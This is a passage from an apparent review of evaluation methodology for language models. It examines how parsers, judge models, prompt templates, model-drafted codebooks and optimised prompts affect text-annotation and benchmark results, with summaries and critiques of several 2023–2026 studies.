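The extraction models made different mistakes. They sometimes assigned a label to a contradictory answer, and sometimes answered the question themselves instead of reporting the tested model's answer. For example, if the tested model wrote "The author welcomes the closure, so the label is oppose", an extractor might return "support" because that fits the post, which would give the tested model credit for a label it didn't choose.

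The parser (the program that extracts the label) can have a large effect on text classification results. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (July 2026), Dwivedi and Soni had five models sort 200 AG News articles into four topics. They scored Llama 3.3 70B's outputs with an original and a corrected parser. The table gives the macro-F1 and the share of answers without a recognised label for each parser.

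| Solved examples in prompt | Unrecognised, original → corrected | Macro-F1, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% → 0% | 0.796 → 0.907 |
| 2 | 62.0% → 0% | 0.366 → 0.635 |
| 5 | 76.0% → 2.0% | 0.256 → 0.785 |

Adding five examples to the prompt seemed to lower F1 by 0.54 with the original parser, but the drop was 0.12 with the corrected one, so most of the apparent effect came from the scoring. In the zero-shot test, the correction moved the model from fourth to first among the five models.

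Dwivedi and Soni blame long answers in which the label comes at the end of a sentence, but this explanation is doubtful. The original parser, as printed, searches for the label anywhere in the answer and ignores capitalization, so it would find "World" in their own example of a failure. Answers were also limited to 20 tokens, which would have cut that example off before it reached the label. The figures are a good reason to report how many answers a parser rejects, but they don't show what went wrong here.

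Scoring rules can also mark wrong answers as correct. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to name, in one sentence, the plant, disease or condition in farm images. They scored the answers with a judge model and with fuzzy string matching, which accepts partial overlap with the correct name. Fuzzy matching gave scores 4.7 to 17.4 points higher than the judge did. It accepted "early blight" when the correct disease was "Target Spot", but rejected "okra" for a plant labelled "Ladies finger". One model, MiniCPM-V-4.7, ranked second by fuzzy matching and sixth by the judge.

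### Judges and close categories

Checking an answer against a reference is easy when the options are "support" and "oppose", but harder if the Mill Road codebook separates "support" from "conditional support". Suppose the model writes that the author "welcomes the closure, though deliveries will need sorting out". A lenient judge might accept this as a match for either label, so the answer would count as correct whichever of the two the human annotators had chosen.

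If a judge accepts a share $s$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy $A$ receives the score

$$A_{\text{judge}} = sA + f(1-A) = f + (s-f)A.$$

With $s = 0.98$ and $f = 0.40$, true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.60 become 0.81 and 0.75. Both scores are too high, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to about 6. Differences between templates scale by the same factor, $s-f$, so a lenient judge can make a model look less sensitive to its prompt than it is.

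This doesn't explain Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice results, because their judge agreed almost perfectly with human readers on those questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was at least 0.98 on all three multiple-choice benchmarks, but 0.86 on MATH and only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the human readers agreed with each other about as little (0.69 on a related measure). Some of the stability on NarrativeQA could therefore come from the judge's errors.

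To handle similar classes, Ranario and colleagues gave the judge the full list of classes and told it to accept only answers specific enough to rule out every other class. With the final prompt, the judge's verdicts matched a human annotator's on 95 per cent of sampled answers that earlier versions of the prompt had all led it to judge the same way, but on 79 per cent of those where the earlier verdicts had differed. Both figures may be too high, since the researchers wrote the prompt's rules after reviewing errors on the same answers.

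The same answers would score differently under another rule. *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (2026), a study of object recognition for educational games, gives 1 point for a synonym and 0.8 for a broader or narrower term. Calling bok choy a "vegetable" therefore earns 0.8 points, but it would earn nothing under Ranario and colleagues' rule if another vegetable were on the list.

The wording of the judge's own prompt also affects its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks, with two equivalent instructions for each item. Rewording the instruction reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often a judge's verdict changes when the prompt is identical. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test with ten questions and two judges, switching to an equivalent prompt changed which of two responses the judge preferred in 5 of 20 cases. Choosing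 the better of two responses is more subjective than checking an answer against a reference, so a judge that reads labels should be more stable.

When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash itself. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 0.020 with Gemini as the judge to 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini, so most of its apparent prompt sensitivity came from the judge.

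One way to avoid lenient matching is to hide the correct answer from the model that reads the response. Both groups led by Wang gave their classifier only the response and the options. The classifier returned the option chosen, and a program compared it with the correct one. This seems the better design for a codebook with close categories, because a model that isn't given the human label can't use it to resolve an ambiguous answer.

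### Stable averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had three students check answers by hand. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates, 600 answers in total. The next table shows how often a question received the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
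|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. This is fair for ARC-Challenge, where the verdict changed on 7 of 50 questions. On GPQA it changed on 24 of 50, and people made these judgements, so the scoring method doesn't explain the changes. Part of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from their difficulty, because a model that gets nine in ten questions right has less room to vary. Corrected for chance, agreement across templates was 0.77 on ARC-Challenge and 0.67 on GPQA.

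Averages can stay stable while individual answers change because the changes cancel out. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model labels post $i$ correctly under a randomly chosen template. If the posts vary independently, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts, and 200 of those labels depend on the template, with $p_i = 0.5$. The standard deviation of the accuracy is then $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25}/1000$, or 0.7 percentage points. A fifth of the labels would be unreliable, yet the accuracy would look almost as stable as Gemma-2's on ARC-Challenge.

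Paraphrasing the question instead of the template has much the same effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but in the worst case a model gave conflicting results on 47 per cent of questions. On one benchmark, Qwen3 1.7B's original answers and its most common results across paraphrases had exactly the same accuracy, even though they differed on 23 per cent of the questions. Larger models and those that reasoned before answering were more consistent, though GPT-4.1 still gave conflicting results on 30 per cent of the SimpleQA questions. Some of these conflicts were between a wrong answer and no answer, which didn't affect accuracy.

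Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models changed their answers across paraphrases in 15 to 30 per cent of multiple-choice cases. In Ranario and colleagues' image tests, reordering the options barely changed average accuracy (the standard deviation was at most 0.6 points), but only 27 to 64 per cent of questions received the same answer in all five orders. Some of this inconsistency arose because the models sampled their answers at random. Even repeating an identical prompt three times gave the same answer on only 44 to 84 per cent of questions. Hua and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the template is a much more likely cause of the changes they found.

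A judge model can therefore show whether a benchmark average depends on the template without showing whether a particular post would keep its label. A content moderator deciding whether to remove one comment needs individual labels to be stable, as does a researcher who wants to know which residents oppose the closure of Mill Road. Even the right-or-wrong verdicts in the human check are not enough to tell whether the share of residents in each category would change, because a wrong answer can change from "neutral" to "oppose" and still count as wrong.

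## Fourteen political science tasks with codebooks drafted by GPT-5.5

Some texts are much more likely than others to change labels when the template changes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that for most models these tend to be the texts that people disagree on. They used tasks from 14 political science studies, with codebooks that GPT-5.5 drafted to a common template, so their experiment is also a full example of model-assisted task definitions.

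### From a published article to a codebook

Thirteen of the studies appeared in three leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025. Nakamura and colleagues chose the other, Arias's 2022 study of United Nations speeches, as a hard case. The task there is to judge whether a speaker presents climate change as a security threat, a concept that specialists find difficult to define. For each study, Nakamura and colleagues turned one concept into a yes-or-no question and drew 100 texts at random from that study's data.

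Most of the studies hadn't published their coding instructions. Eight had found their categories with topic models, which group texts by the words they share, so they may never have had written rules. GPT-5.5 therefore had a lot of freedom in defining the categories.

The researchers read each article, uploaded it to GPT-5.5 and asked for a definition of at most ten words. They also asked for three rules of at most ten words each, covering "Yes", "No" and borderline cases, plus five keywords and short summaries of the article and its data. They checked every part against the article and corrected what was wrong or incomplete. The template also included a role instruction and a cue to reason step by step.

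Ten words leave little room for a borderline rule. The rule for the UN speeches, "Existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction", identifies a difficult case but not how to label it. The rule for Indian village assemblies is more useful because it counts government schemes as fund allocation only if the speaker discusses funding or amounts.

The summaries create a different problem by revealing the original results. Anyone who labelled the UN speeches first read that permanent members of the Security Council are more likely to treat climate change as a security issue and small island states are less likely. Some speeches make the speaker's country obvious, so this information could push labels towards the published finding.

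### Agreement among people and models

Nakamura and colleagues gave the codebooks to 13 models: seven open ones with 7 to 27 billion parameters, three from the GPT-5 family and three Claude models. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science or public policy, labelled the same 1,400 texts without discussing them. Each of 165 online crowd workers also labelled 20 texts from one study, half of them the texts the models agreed on most and half the texts they agreed on least.

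To measure agreement, the study used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from the label frequencies alone. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction is large when one label is rare. On whether state media videos portrayed Western dysfunction, the three coders agreed 89 per cent of the time, but few videos did, so they would have agreed about 81 per cent of the time by chance. Alpha was only 0.39. On gun control they agreed just 72 per cent of the time, yet alpha was slightly higher, at 0.41.

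The table splits the studies by whether alpha among the three coders was above or below 0.4. Disagreement among models is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ, which is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered "Yes". Its maximum is 0.5.

| Measure | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and coders, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
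| Models match one coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one coder when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models, coders unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models, coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

On the less reliable tasks, all models except Mistral 7B agreed with the coders more than the coders agreed with each other. Inconsistency among the coders can produce this result on its own. Suppose each coder independently follows the most natural reading of a text 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses the other label. Two coders will then agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68 per cent, of texts, while a model that always follows the natural reading will agree with each of them on 80 per cent. The natural reading may still differ from the meaning intended in the original study.

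With three coders and two labels, any disagreement leaves a two-to-one majority. The fourth row therefore shows that the models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the split texts, as often as they would have by copying one of the three coders at random.

Crowd workers agreed less with the three coders than the models did. On the 20-text samples, their average alpha was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models, though the crowd did better in three of the 14 studies.

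Subject specialists also had trouble with the difficult cases. Five of them labelled samples from two of the studies, and they agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60 per cent of the time where the models disagreed. They used the same short codebooks, so the vague rules may have caused as much of their disagreement as the texts did.

### Three codebooks from other researchers

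To check that the results did not depend on the drafted codebooks, Nakamura and colleagues repeated the test on three more datasets with detailed codebooks written by other researchers. One task was to sort manifesto sentences into economic policy, social policy or neither. GPT-5.5's agreement with the original coders was 0.44, compared with 0.45 among the coders themselves. For nostalgia in party manifestos, the figures were 0.54 and 0.56.

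The third task had 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan and only one original label per event. GPT-5.5's agreement with those labels was 0.64, compared with an average of 0.46 for the three researchers.

GPT-5.5 can therefore apply a codebook drafted by others about as reliably as people can. But these tasks were different from the main 14, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 benefited from using its own drafts.

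### Sixty-four prompts for each study

Nakamura and colleagues also tested which parts of the template matter. They included or omitted each of six components in every combination, which gave $2^6 = 64$ prompts per study. Running all of these prompts on the seven open models produced 627,200 labels. They then used a regression to estimate how much each component raised a prediction's average agreement with the three human labels.

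| Component | Estimated gain in agreement |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | +0.031 |
| Label wording (the five keywords) | +0.016 |
| Role instruction | +0.013 |
| Definition | +0.006 |
| Step-by-step reasoning cue | +0.006 |
| Summaries of article and data | +0.003 |

Classification rules helped most, but they raised agreement by only about 3 percentage points. If the effects add up, the whole template raises agreement by 7.5 points. Each estimate averages over prompts with and without the other components, so a definition may help more when the prompt has no rules.

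The two prompts that the study prints in full tell the model to think step by step and then to respond only with "Yes" or "No", so a model without hidden reasoning can't write out its reasoning before answering. If the other prompts were similar, it is unsurprising that the reasoning cue had little effect.

The summaries had a near-zero effect, which is somewhat reassuring about the leaked findings. A bias is still possible, because the human coders had read the same summaries and could have shifted in the same direction.

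Labels can also change substantially without the change showing in average agreement. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt about investors while trying to preserve its meaning. Restructuring the clauses shifted the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while substituting synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

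Nakamura and colleagues also measured how sensitive each text was to the choice of prompt, by calculating the chance that two prompts drawn at random from the 64 would give it different labels. In the table, the figure before the arrow is for texts on which all three coders agreed, and the figure after it is for texts on which they disagreed.

| Model | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
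|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.041 → 0.165 | 0.055 → 0.177 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 → 0.135 | 0.040 → 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.053 → 0.161 | 0.056 → 0.131 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 → 0.157 | 0.071 → 0.132 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.072 → 0.137 | 0.095 → 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 → 0.181 | 0.108 → 0.235 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 → 0.173 | 0.217 → 0.190 |

The human coders disagreed on 395 of the 1,400 texts, or 28 per cent. These texts account for about 59 per cent of GPT-OSS's prompt disagreement but only 27 per cent of Mistral's. Ambiguity seems to explain much of the prompt sensitivity in GPT-OSS, the stronger model. Mistral's labels changed just as easily on texts the coders agreed on, which suggests that it had trouble following the instructions.

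Random sampling of answers cannot explain the pattern in every model. When Gemma 3 27B labelled each text ten times with the same prompt, its label changed on only 2 per cent of the split texts. GPT-OSS's label changed on 41 per cent of them, so some of its apparent prompt sensitivity could be random variation.

A likely explanation is that a new prompt makes a model slightly stricter or more lenient, which changes the label only for borderline texts. These changes need not cancel out, because a more lenient prompt could move many of those texts from "No" to "Yes" and so raise the share of "Yes" labels.

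### Rewriting one codebook

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether replacing vague rules with better ones would reduce disagreement, using Schub's study of advice within the US government during Cold War crises. Annotators decided whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. One of the researchers wrote a more detailed codebook, and the coders and models labelled the same 100 texts again.

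Alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to follow.

The coders may have improved partly through practice, since they had seen the texts before and one of them had written the new codebook. The crowd workers had neither advantage. Ten were randomly assigned to the old codebook and 12 to the new one. The chance that two answers to the same text differed was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. The workers' agreement with the three coders was also higher with the new codebook, at 66 per cent compared with 60, but this difference was not statistically significant.

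It is less clear which part of the rewrite helped. Nakamura and colleagues credit clearer definitions and rules, but these are almost identical in the two versions they publish. The main difference is four example texts, two political and two military. The supposedly original rules are also far longer than ten words, so the appendix may list the revised version by mistake. Either way, the new codebook contains solved examples, so this part of the experiment was no longer strictly zero-shot.

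### When human annotators get different instructions

Human annotators can also be sensitive to instructions. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same ten prompts per task to people and to five open models. The tasks were rating how offensive a text was and classifying its emotion. Each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task, and ten people labelled every text under each version.

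The researchers measured how far each change moved the distribution of labels, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher human average may not mean that people are more sensitive, because each text and prompt had only ten human answers, compared with 100 from each model, and small samples differ more by chance. Even changing a conjunction in the instructions gave a divergence of 0.31 or 0.32 for people, so most of the human average is probably noise.

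The type of change mattered much less to people than to the models. The standard deviation of divergence across conditions was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models. Still, five of nine changes had a statistically significant effect on people's offensiveness ratings: two new sets of labels, added definitions, a request for a confidence score and a reversed label order. Three of nine significantly affected their emotion labels: synonyms for the labels, misspelled labels and a request to be careful. About one of the 18 tests would be significant by chance.

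Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that typos and label order affect people less than models. That seems right, though each evidently had some effect on people. Both tasks are subjective, and instructions would probably matter less for clearer tasks.

These results make it harder to treat human labels as a fixed standard. If a researcher adds a definition to the model's prompt and the model changes its label for a borderline post, people who read that definition might have changed theirs too. Comparing the model with labels collected under the old instructions would count the change as an error. In the same experiment, models and people generally gave more similar answers when given the same instructions.

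### What the design leaves open

Giving people and models the same codebook makes the comparison between them fair, but it can hide mistakes in the codebook. If GPT-5.5 defined a concept too narrowly and the researchers missed it, all the annotators would apply the narrow definition and might still agree very well. In three studies, Nakamura and colleagues compared their labels with the original human labels and found that they disagreed with those no more than with each other's. The other 11 studies had no such check. Specialists helped with two of them, but they also used the drafted codebooks.

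GPT-5.5 both drafted the codebooks and labelled texts with them, so its results could include an advantage from reading its own wording. The 64-prompt test cannot reveal such an advantage because it left out GPT-5.5 and the other commercial models. It also included or omitted parts of the drafts but did not replace them with human-written versions. Testing whether a model labels texts better with its own prompts requires prompts from several authors for the same task, and Nakamura and colleagues had no full set of human-written codebooks for the 14 studies.

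*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did compare different codebooks on the same texts. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook for 30 types of tutor remarks, including "none". GPT-5.6 Sol revised an early version in several ways, and six other models applied each version to 4,032 remarks the experts had labelled.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
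| Experts' early version | 53.4% |
| Model's revision, no expert input | 53.1% |
| Model's revision, experts checked 12 labels | 53.7% |
| Experts' version after six months | 57.8% |
| Model's revision, based on experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

The model's rewriting did not help without new information from the experts, and having them check part of the rewrite barely helped. The best version came from asking the experts to label 120 remarks and explain their choices. This took each expert less than three hours, but they already knew the task well.

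Nakamura and colleagues' procedure resembles the checking condition, since people reviewed a model-written draft. However, GPT-5.5 had the original article, while GPT-5.6 Sol had only an early codebook and examples of models disagreeing. The result from He and colleagues is still a reason for researchers to decide some difficult cases themselves before a model writes the rules.

### Bounds for ambiguous texts

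Some texts remain ambiguous even with a good codebook. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range that covers every defensible labelling. Of $N$ texts, let $a$ be the number that are ambiguous and $k$ the number of unambiguous ones labelled "Yes". The share of "Yes" texts, $\theta$, then satisfies

$$\frac{k}{N} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{k+a}{N}.$$

The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as "No" and the upper bound counts every one as "Yes".

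Suppose a model labels 420 of 1,000 Mill Road posts as supporting the closure. If 150 posts are ambiguous, including 65 of the 420, then 355 posts clearly express support. The bounds are 35.5 per cent, if none of the ambiguous posts support the closure, and 50.5 per cent, if all of them do. The simple count of 42 per cent suggests that supporters are a minority, but the range allows for a narrow majority.

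Finding all 150 ambiguous posts would require someone to read the whole dataset. Nakamura and colleagues instead use disagreement among several models as a provisional flag, $\hat{A}_i$, and correct it with a random sample that a person reads:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \hat{A}_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi}\left(A_i - \hat{A}_i\right).$$

Here $A_i$ is 1 if text $i$ is ambiguous and 0 otherwise, $S_i$ is 1 if the person read the text, and $\pi$ is the probability of selecting it. The sum of the corrected flags, $\tilde{A}_i$, estimates $a$, and the sum of $1-\tilde{A}_i$ over the texts labelled "Yes" estimates $k$. Suppose the models flag 100 of 1,000 posts and the researcher reads 200 at random, so $\pi = 0.2$. If the models flagged 20 of those 200 but the researcher finds 30 ambiguous, each of the ten additional posts represents five in the full dataset, and the estimated total is $100 + 10/0.2 = 150$. The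 sample has to be random because models sometimes all choose the same label for an ambiguous post, and a researcher who read only the flagged posts would miss these.

The bounds do not include sampling error, and the simple version assumes that the labels of unambiguous texts are correct. A more general version also corrects labelling errors found in the sample.

Nakamura and colleagues applied that version to the UN speeches, where they judged 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous. Different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated difference between groups of countries. (How often model labels lead to false findings is a separate question.)

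The reversal is a worst case, in which every ambiguous passage gets the label that changes the estimate most. But ambiguous passages can resemble one another. For example, one speech about the Maldives describes climate change as a threat to the country's survival without mentioning security. The first codebook left such cases open, while a later version counts an urgent threat to survival as a security threat. Changing that one rule could relabel many speeches at once by small island states, one of the groups the original study compared.

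## Whether a prompt favours the model that wrote it

GPT-5.5 may have had an unfair lead on the 14 political science tasks because it labelled texts with codebooks it had drafted. This author advantage is the extra accuracy a model gets from a template it wrote, beyond the gain that template would give every model.

A model might do better with a prompt it wrote because its own wording is more predictable to it, which could apply to any template it drafts or paraphrases. An optimised prompt might also help one model in particular by correcting errors that only that model tends to make, even if a different model wrote the prompt.

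### Familiar wording

Models do become more certain when they read their own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five instruction-tuned models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answer the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all five sets of answers, and the researchers measured the average entropy of its next-token predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

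where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so one model's unusually predictable style can't explain the effect. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats is like narrowing a choice from three equally likely words to two.

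The effect is probably smaller for templates, because they usually appear in the user's turn. It was largest when the text appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model were still writing it. When the text was in the user's turn, an early training version of OLMo-3 32B was less certain after its own text than after text by other models, but later training reversed this.

A model can also become more certain without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model chooses between "support" and "oppose" for a Mill Road post. If a template it wrote raises the probability of "support" from 0.6 to 0.9, entropy falls by 0.35 nats, but the predicted label stays the same. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured uncertainty about open-ended text, so their results make it plausible that a model classifies better with its own prompts, but don't show that it does.

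### Corrected errors

Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, describe how an optimiser can adapt a prompt to a model that did not write it. They separate the model that proposes prompts from the model that answers the questions. At step $t$, the proposing model writes

$$p^{(t+1)} = M_{\text{proposal}}\left(p^{(t)}, B;\, p^{\text{meta}}\right),$$

where $p^{(t)}$ is the current prompt and $p^{\text{meta}}$ contains the instructions for rewriting it. The batch $B$ holds sample questions, their correct answers and the answering model's outputs. The answering model's mistakes therefore influence the new prompt even though another model writes it. In most of these experiments, GPT-4 wrote the prompts and an older OpenAI model answered.

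Some of the resulting rules fit the examples too closely. In one test the numbers were in base 8, but GPT-4 was not told this. It inferred from the examples that it should add 2 to the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 50, and 22 otherwise. This rule gives the correct base-8 answers for 5 + 6 and 75 + 7, but it makes 1 + 1 equal 4.

A rule can be tailored to one model's tendencies in the same way. If model A keeps classifying "about time" as a complaint, an optimiser may add a rule that the phrase signals support. Model B, which never made this mistake, gains nothing from the rule and may start to misclassify sarcastic posts.

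Paraphrasing can also adapt a prompt to one model if researchers keep only the versions on which that model scores best. A single draft or paraphrase written without labelled data and used unchanged can't be adapted this way, so any advantage it gives the model that wrote it must come from something like familiar wording.

### Prompts exchanged between models

Most of the evidence concerns optimised prompts. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tuned a prompt for each of 11 models, then gave each prompt to the other ten models. The optimiser, GEPA, has a language model diagnose errors and rewrite the prompt. The task was ANLI, in which a model decides whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

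On 400 test items, the borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 per cent and left 90.4 per cent of predictions unchanged. About 38 labels therefore changed in an average pairing, but most of these changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong label with another. The main exception was Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model. Only 54 per cent of its labels stayed the same when it used the prompt tuned for Llama 4 Maverick.

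Both averages compare a prompt tuned for another model with the untuned baseline prompt. They show that tuning a prompt for one model did not generally help another, but they don't measure how much accuracy a model loses by using another model's prompt instead of its own.

A borrowed prompt might still make a model label texts more like the model it came from. To test this, Chlenski and colleagues used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities. With $\ell_D$ and $\ell_R$ as the baseline log-odds of the donor and the recipient, and $\ell'_R$ as the recipient's log-odds under the donor's prompt, they computed the correlation

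$$r\left(\ell_D - \ell_R,\; \ell'_R - \ell_R\right).$$

The average correlation was 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 14B and about zero for GPT-4o. The high value is weaker evidence than it looks, because $-\ell_R$ appears in both of the quantities being correlated. A prompt that only made Qwen less confident could produce a positive correlation without moving Qwen towards any particular donor.

Transfers were more successful in chess. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gave models a position and a list of legal moves. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct. The researchers took one tuned prompt from each of seven models and tried it on the others. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised the recipient's accuracy above its baseline, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged.

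The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a model that can only choose among the legal moves, improved the accuracy of all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5 to 17.6 per cent, while the best optimiser averaged 16.3 per cent when tuning for DeepSeek directly. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave the largest gain on its own model but lowered the accuracy of five of the other seven.

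Lesort and colleagues used scores on the test puzzles to choose which prompts to transfer, so a prompt's measured gain on its own model is probably too high. Some prompts also contained solved examples, so the test was not purely zero-shot.

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between borrowed prompts and a model's own tuned prompts. Its optimiser, GRACE, revises a prompt using both correct and incorrect answers, and shortens it when progress stalls. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

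| Tested model | Initial prompts | Tuned on DeepSeek-V3 | Tuned on the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.9 | 85.2 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 93.8 |

The prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 helped all three models, but they helped DeepSeek-V3 most. GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 points lower on average with these prompts than with prompts tuned on itself. Much of this gap comes from a task about geometric shapes, on which GPT-4.1 scored 52 per cent with the prompt tuned on DeepSeek-V3 and 94.5 per cent with its own. The average gap on the other four tasks was about 6 points.

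DeepSeek-V3 gained more than GPT-4.1 from the same prompts. Shi and colleagues had picked tasks on which DeepSeek-V3 did poorly with the original instructions, but its room to improve doesn't explain the larger gain, since GPT-4.1 started lower. A prompt tuned on one model can evidently contain both general guidance and corrections that suit only that model.

### The model that wrote the tuned prompts

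These transfers varied the model that a prompt was tuned for, which may not be the model that wrote it. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed the new instructions for every model in the chess study, and Shi and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as their optimiser. A large gain on the target model therefore isn't evidence that models work better with prompts they wrote themselves.

The same results allow a rough check of whether prompts work better on models from the same developer as the model that wrote them. Tuning with GRACE raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 16.7 points and GPT-4.1's by 19.5. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote both sets of prompts, as the general description of the method implies, its prompts helped OpenAI's model at least as much as DeepSeek's own.

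The chess results give little evidence that prompts written by Gemini 3.5 Flash favour the closely related Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Flash Lite had the largest gain, 7.6 points in average accuracy with the best optimiser, but two methods that only add solved examples, with no new instructions from Gemini 3.5 Flash, raised its accuracy by 6.1 and 6.9 points. GEPA, which did use Gemini's rewriting, raised Flash Lite by only 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.0 for Qwen3.8 27B.

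One result, however, is weak evidence of a family advantage. COPRO, an optimiser that changes only the instructions, raised Flash Lite's score by 2.8 points and no other model's by more than 0.7, but the standard deviation of Flash Lite's scores over three runs was 3.5 points.

### Optimised and hand-written prompts for annotation

In *Prompt Selection Matters*, Abraham, Arnal and Marie (2025) compared optimised prompts with ordinary hand-written ones on seven annotation tasks, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote five prompts per task: a minimal one, one with explanations, and versions that added solved examples, a role or a request for reasoning.

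Abraham and colleagues' optimiser started from a simple prompt and had a language model rephrase it. In each round, it scored eight prompts on 400 labelled texts, kept the best two and had the model write three new versions of each. After 15 rounds, they tested the best prompt on the remaining texts. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for four of the tasks.

| Task | Minimal prompt | Best hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
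|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 57.0 | 65.2 | 62.5 |
| Emotion | 78.7 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| Sentiment | 60.5 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Offensive language | 71.4 | 80.6 | 75.0 |

The optimised prompt beat all the hand-written ones on four of the seven tasks, though by only 0.2 points on emotion. It came second on sentiment and near the middle on hate speech and offensive language. Optimisation was therefore a fairly safe choice, but a person who wrote a good explanation could often do as well.

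Choosing the best of many prompts may account for much of the improvement over the minimal prompt. The optimiser could try up to 92 different prompts per task, while the researchers wrote five. The winning hate speech prompt differed little from the minimal one, yet scored 5.5 points higher. A fair comparison of human and model wording would give people and the model the same number of attempts and the same labelled texts. The experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether the winning prompts would have helped other models as much.

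Ye and colleagues report a similar comparison for a much longer prompt, in which a company's engineers had written more than 5,000 tokens of instructions for sorting user queries into a hierarchy of categories. Optimisation improved the F1 score by 8.0 per cent. The model that rewrote the prompt again received labelled errors, so the gain doesn't show that it would have written a better first draft.

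The codebook experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to testing rewriting alone. When GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook without expert input, results did not improve. But other models did the labelling, so the experiment could not measure whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have done better with its own revision.

### An analogy from model-written tests

There is clearer evidence that models have an advantage on test questions they write themselves. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test. All three models translated every set of texts. The researchers defined a model's self-bias as its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests:

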